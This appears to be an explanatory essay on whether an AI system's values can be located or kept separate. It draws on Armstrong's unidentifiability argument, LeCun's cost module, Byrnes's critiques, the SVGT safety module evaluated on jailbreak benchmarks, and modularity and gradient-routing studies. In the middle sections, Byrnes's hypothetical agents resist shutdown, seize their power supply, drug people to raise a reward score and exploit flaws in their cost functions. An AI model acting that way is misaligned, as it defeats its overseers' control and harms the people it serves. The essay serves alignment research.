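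Preferring the simplest account, a rule known as Occam's razor, gives little reason to choose the sensible account over the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the dinner model's policy takes 1,000 bits, and a sensible account of its wants and mistakes takes 1,300. The reversed account is the same program with an added instruction to flip the sign of both parts, so it might take 1,310. Flipping the reversed account gives back the sensible one, so neither can be longer than the other by more than the length of the flip instruction.

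The rote account does even better. Every correct account has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The rote account is just the policy with a reward of zero attached, so it might take 1,005. A sensible account also has to distinguish mistakes from preferences. Suppose the model sometimes recommends a bean soup made with beef stock. It may have missed the stock, or its values may allow a little meat. We can't tell which from the policy alone, so any account that distinguishes them has to include extra information.

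Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a rote account is about as simple as any account can be, and that a reversed account is about as simple as the one it reverses, provided the programming language isn't contrived to favour the sensible account. They also showed that the problem remains when running time is counted as well as length. They conjecture that a sensible account of a human is longer, mainly because human biases are so irregular. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture may not hold for a small network that behaves regularly, but reversed accounts would still be a problem.

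Even simple tests of a model's values depend on assumptions about how it plans. The locksmith's manual test, for instance, assumes that the model acts sensibly on its values.

People make judgements like this about one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't learn these beliefs, which the paper calls normative assumptions, from observation alone. Engineers who train chat models on human preferences also have to choose normative assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that such methods always assume, openly or not, a model of how people express preferences, and that a poor model can lead to a poor estimate of what people want.

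Dennett could dismiss the second row of the table, the agent that loves beef and always avoids it, because the intentional stance starts by treating the system as rational. Chalmers thinks that acting in ways you believe will get you what you want is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. Both therefore build a normative assumption into the idea of a goal. That assumption rules out absurd accounts but neither explanation of the beef stock, since each describes a fairly rational agent.

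### Whether looking inside settles it

Armstrong and Mindermann used a poker example to consider whether seeing the agent's algorithm would help. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, one of 990 possible hands, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the hand is decided.

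She may want money and think she'll probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence to mean that he has the tens. She calls either way. But an observer who could read the program she is running could tell what she wants. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's below half.

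This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" has to track the chance of winning. The neurons in a trained network have no names, so an observer would have to supply them.

In a follow-up essay, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes three levels of knowledge about an agent. An observer may know only its inputs and outputs, may also know its internal algorithm, or may also know the correct labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He argues that the algorithm doesn't determine the labels. In his diagram, an observer could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and the arrows between the parts would still fit. The observer could also label nearly the whole agent "action selector" and leave "preferences" as a small part that only passes information along. That labelling is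 simpler than a sensible one because it needs fewer boundaries.

Suppose researchers look inside the dinner model and find two parts. Part A outputs −1 for lentils and +1 for beef, and part B picks the dish with the lowest number. This tells them something that behaviour couldn't, which is that the model chooses by comparing numbers rather than by rote. But they could interpret A's output as a penalty, in which case the model values lentils more, or as a reward, in which case it values beef more and perversely picks the dish it values less.

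For some purposes, the label doesn't matter. If engineers want the model to recommend cheap dinners, they can make part A output low numbers for cheap dishes, and part B will pick those dishes under either label. Reversed signs are therefore a much less serious problem for someone who wants to control a network than for someone who wants to learn what a person wants and give it to them. But engineers who reuse part A elsewhere, for instance to judge another model's recommendations, need to know whether a higher number means a better or a worse dish.

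The question about the beef stock is different. Researchers could probe whether the network represents the soup as meatless and check that later layers use this representation. If so, the recommendation looks like a mistake. They could also test this without looking inside the network, by mentioning the stock in the request. Either way, they assume that a model whose values favour meatless food would change its recommendation once corrected.

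Armstrong suggests adding assumptions until the label "preference" fits only things that are clearly preferences. One such assumption is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. In a chat model, this would distinguish values from passing beliefs about the current request, but not from general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because values and general knowledge both depend on weights that don't change between requests.

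A commenter on the essay was more hopeful about simplicity, arguing that programs with reusable parts are shorter than programs full of copied code, and that a separate preference can be useful in describing an agent. When two hockey teams switch ends, for example, it's easier to say that each team now wants to score in the other goal than to describe every player's movements again. Armstrong replied that humans find some divisions easy because they have a theory of mind, and that the same divisions may not be simple for an agent without one. He thought this needed empirical work.

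Another commenter questioned whether preferences had to be part of the agent, since they might be some function of many parameters, f(a, b, c, …), that observers compute and the agent never does. Inflation is like this, because statisticians calculate it from thousands of prices and no shop stores the figure. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, though he thought they might turn out to be a natural one. If a network's values are like inflation, engineers could still estimate them from its weights and watch for changes. But altering the values would mean changing many of the parameters used in the calculation, most of which would also have other functions.

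## The case for building values into the architecture

Some researchers would design a system so that its values are separate from its other functions from the start. One part would evaluate, and other parts would perceive, predict and plan. The designers would then know where the values are without having to search for them or untangle them.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional networks behind much of computer vision, is the best-known advocate of building values into the architecture. LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that large language models depend on fine-tuning.

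### An agent with a cost module

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches a plan for a whole agent. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state that each action would lead to. A cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. In slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) attaches a cost to every state along the way:

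total cost = C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T)

Because the modules are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change the total. It adjusts the actions to make the total as low as it can, then acts.

Suppose a kitchen robot can fetch a pan in two steps by passing a lit stove, or in five by going round the table. Its cost module adds 0.5 for each step and 4 for getting close to heat. The short route totals 5 and the long one 2.5, so the robot goes round the table. If the designers raise the penalty per step to 2, the short route totals 8 and the long one 10, so the robot passes the stove, though its world model and planning procedure haven't changed. Wentworth hoped to make this kind of edit inside a trained network, but here the designers built the part being edited.

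According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and never learns, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a hard-coded rule. The critic learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later. A robot with a half-empty battery may have no discomfort yet, but its critic can learn that half-empty batteries lead to empty ones.

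LeCun wants neither learning nor outside modification to change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. This would protect its values from tampering, but it would also stop engineers from correcting a mistake in them. His paper does let another module, the configurator, adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times, so whatever controls the configurator would partly control the values.

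A built-in cost module also removes some of the ambiguity that Armstrong described, where an observer can't tell whether a part's output is a reward or a penalty. The designers know that the actor minimises the cost, so a high output is a penalty. They still have to check that the output measures what they intended.

LeCun continues to develop the idea. Brown University (2026) describes him as executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. In his slides, LeCun (2026) says the company's agents plan by using a world model to search for actions, but he still presents the complete architecture, with its safety guardrails, as a long-term vision.

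### Steering and learning in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, sees a similar division in the brain. In *Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, to a learning subsystem, whose output is useless early in life and improves with experience. He assigns the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, to a steering subsystem, whose circuits are innate.

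The steering subsystem can act alone, as when a mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead. It also sends rewards to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex use roughly similar learning algorithms but learn different things because the rewards differ. As a simplified example, the human cortex might get rewards for social status and the squirrel cortex for burying nuts.

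This picture is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes acknowledges that it resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, which divided the brain into layers added one after another during evolution, but he rejects the claim that the layers evolved in sequence. To support the hypothesis, he notes that fruit flies send odour signals both to a region that learns and to one with innate responses. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a remarkable synthesis, but its writer already agreed with much of it, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain.

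Byrnes also uses human examples to argue that values can be separate from ability. Some sociopaths understand science, language and other people well, and can answer questions about ethics correctly, but ethics doesn't motivate them. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts. His evidence includes people he has known personally, and it shows only ability without those instincts, not the reverse. It also concerns brains, which might be more modular than trained networks.

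The steering subsystem doesn't contain all of a person's values. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which depend on both subsystems. The game-playing program AlphaZero shows the difference. Its reward in chess is just +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but training gives its network detailed preferences among positions. If someone reversed the reward after training, those preferences would not change until the network was trained again.

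LeCun's agent should respond faster to an edit, since it consults the cost while planning. But LeCun also wants the agent to save computation by training a fast policy on the results of its planning. After enough trips round the table, the kitchen robot could take that route without calculating any costs. If its designers then changed the cost module, the robot would keep taking the old route until it planned the trip again and retrained the policy. Even in an agent with a separate cost module, some of the values would end up in the policy.

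### A value module for a language model

Unlike these two proposals, *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from a language model and adds a value module to it. They argue that every layer changes the residual stream, so value signals in it are fragile and can give way to the demands of the task. Their Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT) freezes the original model, called the backbone, and does the value evaluation in a small separate network.

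The module takes the backbone's activations at one layer in the middle or later part of the network, such as layer 20 of 28. It condenses them into one list of numbers for the text so far and another for the user's prompt. An encoder turns these into a point z in a "value space" of 128 or 256 dimensions. One path of the encoder checks for signs of harm regardless of context. The other compares the text with the prompt, because the same reply can be harmless after one question and harmful after another.

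A discriminator, a classifier that separates harmful text from harmless text, gives z a risk score. The module then uses the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest, to compute a correction. The discriminator is a single linear layer, so its gradient is the same list of weights w everywhere. With the paper's default settings, the calculation reduces to:

score = w·z + b

correction = −(score / |w|²) × w, if the score is above zero

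Suppose the value space had only two dimensions, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (2, 1). The score is 10 and |w|² is 25, so the correction is (−1.2, −1.6). Adding it to z gives (0.8, −0.6), where the score is exactly zero. The correction always points in the same direction and is just long enough to reach the boundary between harmful and harmless. Only its length varies, so the value space passes on only one number, the text's distance past the boundary.

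To feed this signal back into the backbone, the module combines the correction with the current activations to make five to ten vectors called bridge tokens, which don't correspond to any words. It places them between the prompt and the response, where the attention heads in later layers can process them like ordinary tokens. Every five words or word pieces, it repeats the calculation and updates the bridge tokens to a mix of 80% old values and 20% new ones, which keeps the guidance from changing abruptly.

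Chen and colleagues trained the module in three stages:

1. The context-free path and the discriminator learned to classify single texts as harmful or harmless, using 30,000 examples from each of three datasets.
2. The context-sensitive path learned from 60,000 pairs of prompts and responses. The first path continued to learn, but at a fiftieth of the rate.
3. With everything else frozen, the part that makes the bridge tokens learned from 60,000 prompts with safe responses. The training rewarded it for making the backbone predict those responses and for lowering the discriminator's score at every token. A smaller term kept the bridge tokens close in size to ordinary activations.

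### What the module achieved

The backbones were GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards. Chen and colleagues first tested whether the discriminator could tell harmful responses from harmless ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The two larger models scored above 90% on both test sets, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. Taking the prompt into account raised scores by about 10 to 12 points on BeaverTails but slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on WildGuardMix.

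The paper's main claim is that SVGT "generally" reduces harmful scores by over 70%. On WildGuard prompts, the reductions ranged from 72% to 89% across the four backbones. On BeaverTails, only Mistral's score fell by more than 70%, while the other three fell by 45% to 53%. The module's own discriminator produced these scores, and the third stage of training had directly optimized the bridge tokens to lower them.

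The results on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks on safety training, are better evidence because a separate classifier scores the output. Chen and colleagues tested 200 harmful behaviours with five attack prompts each. SVGT cut the rate of successful attacks by 72% to 80%, depending on the backbone. On 100 of the prompts, four outside judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put Llama's attack success rate at 63% to 67% without the module and 19% to 21% with it.

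The paper compares SVGT with a safety instruction in the prompt and with three other methods. DPO fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse responses. ITI adds steering directions to selected attention heads. RE-Control uses a separate value model to adjust activations as the text is generated. The results for Llama were:

| Method | Harmful score, WildGuard | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Perplexity |
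|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.7 | 67.0% | 6.71 |
| Safety instruction | 13.7 | 37.0% | 6.92 |
| DPO | 8.3 | 25.5% | 9.21 |
| ITI | 13.0 | 28.7% | 11.01 |
| RE-Control | 12.2 | 30.5% | 9.54 |
| SVGT | 7.8 | 18.5% | 7.34 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. SVGT raised it by 9% for Llama, far less than the other methods that alter the model's weights or activations, and slightly lowered it for GPT-2 and Mistral. Half of the test text was safe responses from WildGuardMix, which also supplied training examples, so the measure may favour SVGT a little. Llama's accuracy fell from 55% to 53% on a general knowledge test and from 64% to 61% on school mathematics. Llama also refused 16.4% of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 14.8%. The module made generation 52% to 65% slower.

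Part of the gain comes from how the signal returns to the backbone. When Chen and colleagues added the correction directly to the residual stream, Llama's harmful score on WildGuard was 13.3 instead of 7.8, and its perplexity rose to 10.28.

Another comparison helps show what the value module itself contributes. Prefix tuning gives the backbone the same ten learned vectors to attend to for every prompt. Trained with the same safety loss, it cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 67% to 31.5%. That is nearly three-quarters of SVGT's reduction, even though prefix tuning doesn't evaluate the text while the model is running. The remaining 13 percentage points are the best available estimate of what SVGT gains from reading the current state and updating its guidance, at least on this one backbone.

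### How independent the module is

Chen and colleagues describe the value computation as structurally isolated from the backbone. Its weights are in a separate module, and removing that module restores the original model, so it passes the removal test by construction. But without the module, Llama already refused 27.5% of the HarmBench attacks and Mistral refused 18.4%. Those refusal tendencies remain in the backbone, so the combined system has values in two places.

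The module also sees only the backbone's activations, so it can't detect a harm that those activations don't represent. Chen and colleagues report that the discriminator fails in about 10% of cases, especially when several steps of reasoning or a role-play obscure a request's purpose. In Byrnes's account of the brain, by contrast, the steering subsystem has its own senses. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise a dark shape overhead, but its genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. They therefore connect the escape response to a separate, innate detector.

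SVGT can use learned representations because it is added after the backbone is trained and learns from labelled examples where the backbone represents harm. In that respect, it resembles a probe joined to a steering method more than it resembles LeCun's hard-wired cost. It is also specific to its backbone, and Chen and colleagues trained a new module for each one.

They tested how well the module's judgements carry over to new text by comparing its encoder with simpler probes on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations not used in its training. On familiar data, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.88, a larger probe 0.91 and the value encoder 0.96. On ToxicChat, the probes fell to 0.55 and 0.58, close to chance, while the encoder fell to 0.79. So the encoder had learned something more general than the probes had, but it still did worse on new text, and the paper accordingly says that "stable"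 doesn't mean unchanging. The guidance remained useful, reducing successful attacks on Llama from 67% to 23% on 100 ToxicChat prompts.

### Deciding what goes in

A separate module gives engineers a place to put values, but they still have to specify them. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that LeCun's paper devotes only a few sentences to specifying them. The paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and human joy. Byrnes points out that an agent that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to control its own power supply, in case humans decide not to recharge it.

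Designers could remove those drives, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. Almost any other goal, even designing a better solar cell, also gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. He also doubts that treating such agents kindly would be enough, because an agent without a built-in motive for kindness might cooperate only as long as this served its other goals.

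To examine the social drives, he had to guess at the details. Suppose people watch a robot's video recordings and rate each frame for whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a classifier on the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them delirious on heroin could then get top scores for joy, company and praise.

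One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's representations of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help, but thought it could make labelling harder. If the robot is watching someone who feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of the two the robot's representation emphasises. This is a version of the problem of pointing at a learned concept, which Wentworth's proposal also faces.

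Byrnes uses a thought experiment to answer the defence that a vision paper needn't fill in every detail. If people planned to engineer a new intelligent species, he says, they should settle whether it would care about humans before going ahead with the rest of the work. He thinks that a solution probably exists, since humans are sometimes kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write it as code.

SVGT avoids some of these difficulties because it has a narrower role. LeCun's agent would take all its goals from the cost module, so it would lack any goal the module left out. SVGT applies a correction only when its discriminator detects harm, and otherwise relies on the backbone's ordinary helpfulness. Its values come from human-labeled datasets that cover only a general notion of safety. Chen and colleagues suggest swapping in modules for different cultures or individuals, but they say researchers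 still need to study what happens when several competing modules operate at once.

### Whether the rest of the system would work around it

An agent that searches for low-cost outcomes will also find outcomes that its cost module wrongly scores as low-cost. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger its frozen classifier. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures score even better. The module hasn't changed, and the planner is working as designed. The critic is a second source of error because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience, and the planner will favour plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

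SVGT has a small version of this risk. Its third training stage optimised the bridge tokens against a frozen discriminator, so they could have learned to lower the score without making the text safer. The close agreement among the four outside judges suggests that this didn't happen much on HarmBench. However, the test prompts were publicly documented attacks, and prompts optimised against the module itself would be a harder test.

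The rest of the system may also change while the module stays fixed. Byrnes asked how an immutable cost could keep reading a world model whose representations change as it learns. A commenter replied that "immutable" could mean "updated slowly and with care", with engineers revising the cost module between versions of the system. The commenter also thought that the higher levels of the world model might then have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time so that people could keep up. That would severely restrict an agent meant to learn continually.

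SVGT freezes the backbone so that it can't learn to evade the module. But fine-tuning the backbone later, for example to improve its coding, could shift the activations that the module reads, so the developer would have to check the module again and perhaps retrain it.

Finally, values may develop outside the part meant for them. An early forum discussion, *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, raised the possibility that the critic, world model or actor might become what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, with its own objective. Byrnes thinks a hidden planner inside the world model is unlikely and that designers could guard against it.

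In the comments on his essay, Byrnes argued that labelled parts help engineers. Each part may be "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers", but engineers know where it is, what role it plays and how training updates it. A commenter answered that the labels could mislead, because the actor and critic would probably develop partial world models and information about values could leak into the world model. The commenter suggested ignoring the labels and studying the architecture and training methods. Byrnes replied that he could explain how such an agent would go wrong whatever its parts were called. Designers could try to prevent the leak, for example by training the kitchen robot's world model only on whether its predictions come true. If its training also rewarded low costs, it might learn to predict that the stove is cool.

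## Whether networks divide into functional parts

Designers who add a module for values assume that ordinary training won't produce one. Training could produce separable values only if the trained network divides into parts with different functions. Researchers call such a network modular. Even a modular network might not have separable values, because it could do grammar and arithmetic in different parts and still spread its values across both.

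Most tests of modularity use functions, such as adding two numbers or telling which of two signals is stronger, that are much easier to define than values.

### Two copies of one skill

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional parts among individual weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask's training rewarded good performance on one function and penalised every weight kept, so the remaining weights were roughly those needed for that function.

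One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. An extra input selected the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a simple feedforward network, it tended to add even when the input selected multiplication.

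Another network, an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network), had to work out a + b and c + d. It learned a separate addition routine for each, where a programmer would write one and use it twice. The two routines showed a double dissociation, meaning that each worked without the other. With only the a + b weights left, the network always got a + b right but got c + d right 1% of the time, which is chance when there are 100 possible answers. With only those weights deleted, it got a + b right 2% of the time and c + d right 100% of the time.

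The paper's negative finding is about reuse. The networks did specialise, but which weights they shared depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the function being computed. If values behave like addition, the dinner model could learn several separate copies of its tendency towards meatless food, much as shard theory would predict.

### Functions that share neurons

Studies of modularity more often test whether each neuron responds mainly to one function. In most transformers, a typical neuron takes part in many functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that such a network can still be modular, because it can keep two functions apart without giving either one its own neurons.

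Suppose two neurons in the dinner model carry information about how much meat a dish contains (a) and what it costs (b). Neuron 1 outputs a + b and neuron 2 outputs a − b. Later layers recover the meat as half the sum of the two outputs and the cost as half the difference. For a dish with a = 4 and b = 2, the neurons output 6 and 2. An experimenter can delete either neuron, or delete whatever lies along a diagonal axis in the plane of the two outputs:

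| Deleted | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Meat recovered | Cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Axis on which both outputs rise together | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Axis on which one rises as the other falls | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Deleting either neuron corrupts both functions, but deleting a diagonal axis removes one function and leaves the other unchanged. Someone who tested only the neurons would therefore miss a perfect double dissociation.

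Rotating the axes doesn't always help. Suppose instead that neuron 1 outputs a + b and neuron 2 outputs b. Changes in meat now move the outputs along the horizontal axis, and changes in cost move them along a diagonal. These lines are 45 degrees apart, but rotated axes stay at right angles, so no rotation lines up with both. An experimenter can still use slanted axes to delete the meat, which leaves (2, 2), or the cost, which leaves (4, 0).

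Saha and colleagues call modularity unit-level when deleting separate sets of neurons produces a double dissociation, orthogonal when this requires rotating the axes of the activation space, and linear when it requires axes that are not perpendicular.

### Finding the axes and testing them

Nobody knows the right axes of a real network in advance, so Saha and colleagues learn them. They multiply the activations h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

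z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

For networks trained on explicit tasks, researchers adjust the transformation Q until a simple readout can perform task A from z_A alone and task B from z_B alone. The last block holds everything else. Depending on the level of modularity they want to test, they let Q only reorder the neurons, only rotate the space, or also stretch and slant it within a limit.

To ablate z_A, they apply Q at every time step, set z_A to zero, convert back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue. They do the same for z_B and measure accuracy on both tasks under each ablation. Their double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative.

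For example, they trained recurrent networks of 256 units to watch noisy motion and colour signals and report whichever one a cue selected. The intact networks scored 87.2% on both. Deleting the motion subspace cut motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Deleting the colour subspace cut colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The index is the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) minus the larger unintended drop (3.6 points), or about 0.28. Because guessing would score 50%, a perfect dissociation would reach only about 0.37.

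They also tested recurrent networks that had each learned 11 tasks. They used two of the tasks that had nothing in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some of the networks used softplus and others used tanh as the activation function, the fixed operation that turns a unit's input into its output. Softplus gives only positive outputs, and tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1.

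| Axes used | Softplus, 11 tasks | Tanh, 11 tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| Rotated | 0.73 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| Slanted | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units worked mainly for one of the two tasks, so sorting the neurons was enough to separate the functions. In the tanh networks only 30% did, and earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lack modular structure. The best assignment of neurons that Saha and colleagues could find for the tanh networks scored only 0.08, but allowing the axes to rotate separated the functions. The small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks is presumably due to imperfect training of Q, since every rotation is also an allowed slanted map.

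A flexible enough map might create a split that wasn't there. To test for this, Saha and colleagues tried random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned ones, and maps trained on shuffled answers. In the motion and colour networks these scored 0.001 and 0.010, against 0.26 for the learned maps in the same comparison.

The method also fails, as it should, when two tasks rely on the same judgement. One pair of tasks required judging which of two stimuli was stronger, with or without a delay between them. The best score for this pair in any setting was 0.05 for softplus and zero for tanh. A third pair, which shared the same core judgement, scored no higher.

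This result matters most for values, because a value probably depends on capabilities. The dinner model can't favour meatless dishes without recognising meat, and a model can't refuse to help burglars without recognising burglary. If a value and the recognition it depends on share their core computation, as the two judgement tasks do, no choice of axes will fully separate them. If the value is a small extra step that uses the output of the recognition, it might be cleanly separable.

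The motion and colour networks also had a large remainder, z_rest, outside the two subspaces. Deleting it cut accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so both functions need it.

### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models, they measured retrieval, although their abstract says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation".

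They trained Q on examples that share just one property. A sentence and its paraphrase share a meaning, while "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" share a grammatical form. Then they found a new sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared the property that subspace was meant to capture.

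In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the syntax subspace did no better than the semantic subspace at finding sentences with the same form when Q could only reorder neurons. When Q could use slanted axes, the syntax subspace found about 20 times as many of these matches as the semantic subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the style subspace found 16 times as many images in the same style as the content subspace. ResNets, an older family of vision networks, showed little such separation.

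These results pass the reading test from the five grades of localisation, because they show that information about syntax and meaning lies along different axes. They do not yet pass the removal test, because it is still unknown whether deleting the syntax subspace would damage a model's grammar and spare its grasp of meaning. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests of this kind as a next step.

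In their own recurrent networks, a standard regression method found one axis that tracked the motion signal and another that tracked colour, each accounting for about 77% of the variation. But deleting either axis changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Deleting a single axis that predicts a model's values could have similarly little effect on its behaviour.

### Why a transformer might keep things apart

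*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect separate subspaces in transformers. A network that predicts text has to track the hidden state of the world that produced the text. If that state has several independent parts, the network can track each part separately or track every combination of them.

The training data came from five hidden processes running at once, each of which takes two numbers to track. A network needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions to track them separately, but 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track every combination of their three-dimensional states. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, so the vocabulary had 432 tokens plus a start marker, and nothing in a token showed that it combined separate outputs.

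A transformer with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream still learned to represent the five processes separately. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its activations fell to about 10, compared with 135 for the combined representation. The five processes occupied subspaces at right angles to one another. Models with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the full 242-dimensional combined representation, gave similar results.

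When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on each other in ways that separate tracking can't capture, the transformers still learned to track them separately early in training, and added dimensions only gradually. This made their early predictions somewhat less accurate. The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring.

These are tiny models trained on artificial data, and the factors are features of the world being predicted. A model trained on ordinary text might well represent a writer's attitude to meat separately from the writer's subject, if the two vary independently, but it would be representing someone else's values. The model's own tendency to favour meatless dinners might use the same subspace or be unrelated to it.

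### Making modules with a penalty

Training can also push a network to divide. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, borrowed an idea from the brain, where long connections cost space and energy. They gave each neuron in a small network a position on a plane and penalised every weight w according to the distance d between the neurons it joins. Leaving out a constant that sets the balance between length and size, the penalty is:

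cost = λ × sum of log(d|w| + 1)

The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones with the same total weight. At distance 1, two weights of size 1 add 1.39 to the penalty and a single weight of size 2 adds 1.10, before multiplying by λ. During training, the method also swaps neurons' positions whenever this lowers the penalty.

The networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, controlled agents in small grid games. As the researchers raised λ, separate modules emerged for left-right and up-down movement. In the games with moving obstacles, the modules became fully independent. This came with a moderate fall in how often the agents succeeded, and the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal rather than the obstacles.

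In another game, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. Both movement modules kept using the input that identified the key, however strong the penalty on long connections was. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to the task being unsolvable without that input. The network divided by type of movement, while both modules shared the information closest to a goal. The penalty produces modules but doesn't determine their functions.

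### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing lets the experimenter choose. Ordinary training works out, for every weight, how a small change would affect the error on an example. This quantity is the gradient, and training computes it by working backwards from the output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply it by a mask on its way back, with a different mask for different data. If a part of the network has activations a, the rule is:

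output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a, but training treats it as a constant. The output therefore equals a for any mask m, and the whole network still helps produce the answer. The mask changes only the learning. The part learns from the example as usual where m is 1 and learns nothing from it where m is 0.

As a first demonstration, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

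In a language model of 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those tokens, and adding one number to it made the model write about California. They call this spread "absorption". Once a part of the network contains a useful feature, it contributes to predictions on related examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same feature.

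They then used routing to make knowledge removable. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology to a reserved group of neurons and deleted the group after training. The immediate result was poor, because the model's error rose slightly more on ordinary web text than on a set of biology texts. After brief retraining on ordinary text to repair the damage, and an attempt to restore the lost knowledge with two examples, the error remained 0.182 higher on the biology texts and only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 words from the error calculation barely changed these results.

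Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method by masking weight updates directly. Examples labelled as biology update only a reserved set of weights. Some examples labelled as other subjects run with those weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples update all the weights as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

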